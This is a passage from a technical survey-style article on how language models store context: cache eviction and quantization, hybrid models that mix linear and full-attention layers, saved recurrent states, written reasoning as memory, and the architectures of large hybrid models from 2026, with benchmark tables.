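### Windows, eviction and low precision

A sliding window stops the growth, but nothing beyond its reach can affect a prediction. Cutting the cache of a model trained without a window also does damage that has little to do with lost information. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to usually puts its weight on the first token. Rizwan and colleagues cite a model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention. They also report that in one experiment, perplexity rose by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens left the window. Keeping four of them in the cache repaired the damage, although these tokens have almost no meaning. In another experiment, a gate that let heads output nothing cut the first token's share of attention to 4.8%.

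Other methods shrink the cache by deleting some tokens' entries (eviction) or storing each number with fewer bits (quantization). Keeping one token in ten, or two bits per number, makes the cache grow more slowly but still in proportion to the length of the text. The cache stops growing only if developers cap its total size, which makes the transformer a fixed-state model with the same limits on recall as any other.

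Quantization reduces accuracy surprisingly little. *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026) reports that five models always found a single planted fact in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, whether their keys and values were stored in 2 bits or 16. This is an easy test, though, which strong models pass almost perfectly. Even at 2 bits per entry, a vector of 512 entries can hold 1,024 bits, far more than it takes to identify a token. At that precision, the Kimi K3 cache would shrink to about 3 GiB.

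Harder tests do show losses. *AnchorKV* (2026) compares methods that use the same number of bytes. A cache quantized to 3.5 bits scored close to the uncompressed one, but it was less than five times smaller. Among caches compressed 10 and 20 times, the paper's own method scored highest. In *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026), evicting tokens did more damage as the cache got smaller, especially on the longer texts in RULER, a set of synthetic tests of long-context recall. The method that held up best chose which tokens to evict by estimating how much each deletion would change the model's next prediction.

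*The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) describes a test that removed about 95% of the cache and used multiple-choice questions about texts of 128,000 to 2 million words. One version of its method, which groups similar tokens, matched the full cache. Keeping a random sample of tokens did about as well as every other method in the test, with overlapping margins of error. If a random twentieth of the tokens is enough, such questions need little exact recall, so they are a poor test of how much a cache can lose. A better measure is the number of questions that a model answers correctly with the full cache but wrongly after compression. *KVDiagnosis* (2026) collects these cases, which an average score hides.

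Developers accept some loss because a smaller cache makes a model much cheaper to run. *GateSight* (2026) reports tests of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on texts of 260,000 tokens. Cutting the cache to a tenth of its full size let the system process 86 texts at once instead of nine and raised its total output from 74 to 388 tokens per second.

### Mixing fixed-state layers with attention

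Hybrid models replace most attention layers with fixed-state layers and interleave the two kinds, so each layer works on the output of the one below it. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) distinguishes hybrids whose attention layers see the whole text from those whose attention layers have a sliding window. The memory of the first kind still grows in proportion to the length of the text, but more slowly, while the second kind is a fixed-state model. One full-attention layer is enough to meet the growth condition of Chen and colleagues. One such layer of Kimi K3 would store about 8.6 billion bits for a million tokens, so the need for storage doesn't explain why its designers kept 24 of them.

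Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, looked for tasks on which a mixture of the two kinds of layer does better than either kind alone. In their tasks, a model must extract a body of content u and a short control value v from a long text, and the answer depends on both. In the story about the key, u could be a list of objects and their hiding places, and v could be the object the woman needs.

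Their simplest task is selective copying. The text mixes ordinary tokens with number tokens from 1 to N. The latest number token sets how many positions to look back from the end of the text, and the model must return the token there. Suppose N is 100, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the text is a million tokens long. A model made only of state space layers must keep the last 100 tokens, because any of them could be the answer. With an error rate of 10%, this takes about 1,400 bits of state. In a transformer with sliding windows, the windows of all the layers together must span roughly the distance back to the latest number token, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens.

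The first limit is an instance of the recall lower bounds. Cooper and colleagues also state a general version for the whole family of tasks, assuming that the answers to all possible control values together determine u. As printed, the general formula sets no limit, because it subtracts a term that, under this assumption, is at least as large as the first term. The counting argument for selective copying doesn't depend on that formula.

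A two-layer hybrid solves the task. The lower layer, Mamba, stores the latest number and adds it to the representation of every later token. The upper layer, attention with a window of about N positions, uses that number to pick out the right token. The vectors need only about as many entries as the logarithm of the vocabulary size or the text length, whichever is larger.

This hybrid needs at least as much memory as the theorem's lower bound for a pure state space model, because storing the last 100 tokens in its window takes at least the same 1,400 bits. The window has a fixed length, so the hybrid is also a fixed-state model. It needs fewer parameters than a pure state space model and a shorter window than a windowed transformer.

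In the second task, which Cooper and colleagues call associative recall with decoding, the text consists of words with zeros and ones scattered among them. Read in order, the zeros and ones spell out the code number of one word, and the model must return the token that followed the last appearance of that word. The hybrid for this task uses one Mamba layer to assemble the code and two windowed attention layers to do the lookup. It succeeds with 99% probability if the words are drawn uniformly at random, because every word has then almost certainly appeared within a fairly short window. In prose, though, a character's name may have last appeared a hundred pages ago, and the window would have to reach that far.

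The researchers then trained small models to see whether they would find such solutions. On selective copying, hybrids with about 2,000 parameters reached perfect accuracy, while pure models with six times as many reached about 90%. But when the attention layer was below the Mamba layer, the hybrid did no better than a pure model, because the lookup came before the number was available. On the decoding task, the models had three layers and up to about a million parameters. No pure model exceeded 40% accuracy, and the hybrid passed 50%, which is still far from solving the task.

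They also trained models with about 100 million parameters to decode texts of 20 to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The hybrid and the transformer scored within 2 percentage points of each other on short texts, but the hybrid was about 10 points ahead on long ones. When the researchers changed the share of zeros and ones between training and testing, the hybrid was usually the best of the three designs, except after training on texts that were 90% zeros and ones, when pure Mamba scored 86% and the hybrid 80%.

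These results are better evidence of how efficiently a small model can learn than of how well it remembers long texts. Most of the transformers tested had limited attention windows, so the tests show little about a transformer with a full cache. All the tasks were also artificial.

Evidence from language models suggests a similar division of labour. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that when hybrids retrieve information from their context, the linear-attention layers build the query and the full-attention layers use it. In the story, the lower layers would determine that the sentence needs the key's location, and an attention layer would retrieve "piano" from page two. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), linear layers are good at general knowledge and very short contexts, but a model needs attention to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. The paper predicts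 that even with much longer training, linear layers could replace at most a sliding window of a few thousand tokens.

This makes a hybrid's long-range recall depend on very few layers, which later training can damage. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on written reasoning can break long-range recall and recommends preserving how the attention layers select what to read.

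### Saving copies of a recurrent state

Hybrids with full attention keep an entry for every token in a few of their layers. A model can instead save a copy of its whole recurrent state every few hundred tokens. *Memory Caching* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the text into segments, saves the state at the end of each, and lets every later token query all the saved states as well as the current one. The model is an ordinary recurrent network if the whole text is one segment, and comes close to attention if every token is its own segment.

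The model must weight the saved states differently for each query. In linear attention the state is a matrix, and if the model only added up the results from each saved matrix, it could add up the matrices beforehand and keep just their sum, which has a fixed size. Behrouz and colleagues therefore multiply each result by a weight that depends on how similar the current token is to the average token of that matrix's segment. Because these weights change with every token, the model has to keep the matrices separate.

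Memory grows in proportion to the text's length if all segments are equally long. It grows much more slowly if the segment lengths are the distinct powers of two that add up to the text's length, so that a text of 37 tokens has segments of 32, 4 and 1. The number of saved states is then at most about the logarithm of the text's length, but the first half of a 16,000-token text has to fit into one state. For memory to grow at the same rate as predictive information with β = 0.8, the segments would have to lengthen slowly, in proportion to the fifth root of their position in the text.

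Saved states can take more space than a KV cache. A linear-attention head with keys and values of 128 entries has a state of 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. Saving one state per 256-token segment, the length used for the language-modelling results below, would take a quarter of the space of an equivalent KV cache, while saving one per 16-token segment would take four times the space of the cache.

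Behrouz and colleagues added the method to several recurrent designs, including Titans, which stores information about earlier text in some of its weights. The table compares three versions of Titans with a transformer. Perplexity is for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and recall is the average accuracy over six sets of questions about a given text. The FDA column shows results on the regulatory-filings test that Arora and colleagues also used, here with up to 16,000 tokens of text.

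| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Average recall | FDA values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.92 | 41.0% | 71.0% |
| Titans | 15.60 | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Titans, logarithmic number of saved states | 15.49 | 34.4% | 32.4% |
| Titans, segments of equal length | 15.37 | 40.5% | 52.6% |

Saving one state for each segment of equal length lowered the loss by only 0.02 bits per token but raised accuracy on the filings by 20 percentage points. The logarithmic version gained nothing on the filings, which suggests that early text needs finer resolution than one state for thousands of tokens. Titans had a better perplexity than the transformer even without saved states, but it still trailed on the filings with them. When the models had to find a long random identifier, Titans with saved states was ahead of the transformer at 4,000 tokens (89% against 78%) and level at 8,000, but again behind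 at 16,000 (32% against 41%).

Saving states helps recurrent models with recall, but it can apparently also interfere with a model that was doing well without it. Behrouz and colleagues report that all their versions improve on the original recurrent models on LongBench's long-document tasks, but some of their scores fell. With saved states, Titans dropped from 37.1 to 14.8 on sorting questions into categories, and another recurrent design dropped from 38.4 to 32.7 on completing code.

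### Written reasoning as memory

A transformer can also extend its memory by writing out its reasoning before it answers, a practice known as chain-of-thought. Every token it writes stays in the context, where the model can look it up later. A looped transformer instead runs the same layers repeatedly on its internal activations and writes nothing down. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* compares how much each can remember from one step of reasoning to the next. A loop that carries s vectors of d numbers at p bits each can hold s × d × p bits, however often it runs, while a chain of thought gains up to log₂ V bits with each token, where V is the vocabulary size.

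From this, the paper derives a theorem about P-complete problems, the hardest of those that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Most computer scientists believe that no program can solve all of them with a very small working memory. A transformer that writes enough reasoning can solve them, but if that belief is right, a loop whose state grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length can't, even if it runs for very long. The theorem doesn't cover loops that keep a separate vector for every input token, since their memory grows with the input.

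The difference appears only at large scales. Eight vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits hold 524,288 bits, as much as a written scratchpad of about 34,000 tokens. In an experiment with small models, the loop had to follow k chains of pointers at once through a table of 16 cells. With fewer than k vectors, its accuracy averaged 4%. A loop with a vector for every cell reached 99.9% when there were two or more chains. The paper treats the vectors as registers because a single vector had enough bits, in principle, to store several chains. With 16 vectors, training succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so the extra memory wasn't always usable.

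In this comparison, every model can reread its input without using any of its limited memory, so the limit applies to notes on the problem and not to memory of the text. A model with a fixed-size state can't reread its input. Anything it writes passes through the same state as the rest of the text, so writing notes can't raise its capacity and can only help it decide what to keep. Written reasoning works as extra memory only if the model can attend to its own output or reread it from a file.

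### Hybrids in the large models of 2026

By late 2026, several of the largest open models were hybrids. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 use full attention in a minority of their layers and linear attention or sliding windows in the rest. Nvidia builds its Nemotron models from Mamba and attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, and Nvidia kept the design for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), released in the autumn. The table lists three models that use linear attention.

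| Model | Parameters | Fixed-state layers | Layers with a growing cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 12 of 48 |
| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 billion | Kimi Delta Attention | 1 in 4 |

Kimi Delta Attention resembles Gated DeltaNet but has a separate forgetting rate for each row of its state matrix instead of one for each head. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to this design improved performance on information extraction and educational tasks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

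Developers report that hybrids match or beat full attention. The Kimi Team found this in *Kimi Linear* for models of equal size on both short and long texts. The Qwen team's evidence in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) is easier to assess because it compares three otherwise similar models with 25 billion parameters. The pure transformer averaged 49.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.2% for a hybrid with windows of 128 tokens and 53.8% for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet. Both hybrids kept full attention in every fourth layer. However, the benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding on short prompts, where linear layers should do well if *Physics of Language Models* is right. The team adds that the full-attention layers are particularly important for long texts, but these scores don't measure how much recall the hybrid loses.

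Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports long-range recall for a hybrid with 120 billion parameters. The model scored 88.3% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 52.0% for Ling-flash-Base-2.0 and 61.7% for GLM-4.5-Air-Base, two other open models. At a million tokens it scored 71.0%. The models differ in much more than their layers, and Nvidia had trained its own on texts of a million tokens, so the comparison shows only that a hybrid can do well at long range.

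In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each query in the remaining attention layers reads at most about 2,048 tokens, which a small scoring network selects in blocks of four. At a million tokens, this makes the attention step 4.9 times as fast during text generation. It doesn't save memory, because later queries may select any block. *Millie 2* (2026), which describes how to run this model on phones, notes that every token keeps its own key and value.

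The Qwen team compared this selective reading with full attention in the same 12 layers, using a test in which the model must retrieve one of eight similar items hidden in a long text.

| Length of text | Full attention in 12 layers | Selective reading in 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| 256,000 tokens | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| 512,000 tokens | 30.7% | 40.5% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 20.7% | 26.4% |

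Up to 256,000 tokens, reading a small part of the cache worked almost as well as reading all of it. On longer texts, both versions of the model failed on most questions, although the cache still had an entry for every token. The last stage of pretraining used texts of 256,000 tokens, so accuracy collapsed just past the longest texts used in training. On RULER, an easier benchmark, both versions still scored 90% and 93% between 512,000 and a million tokens.
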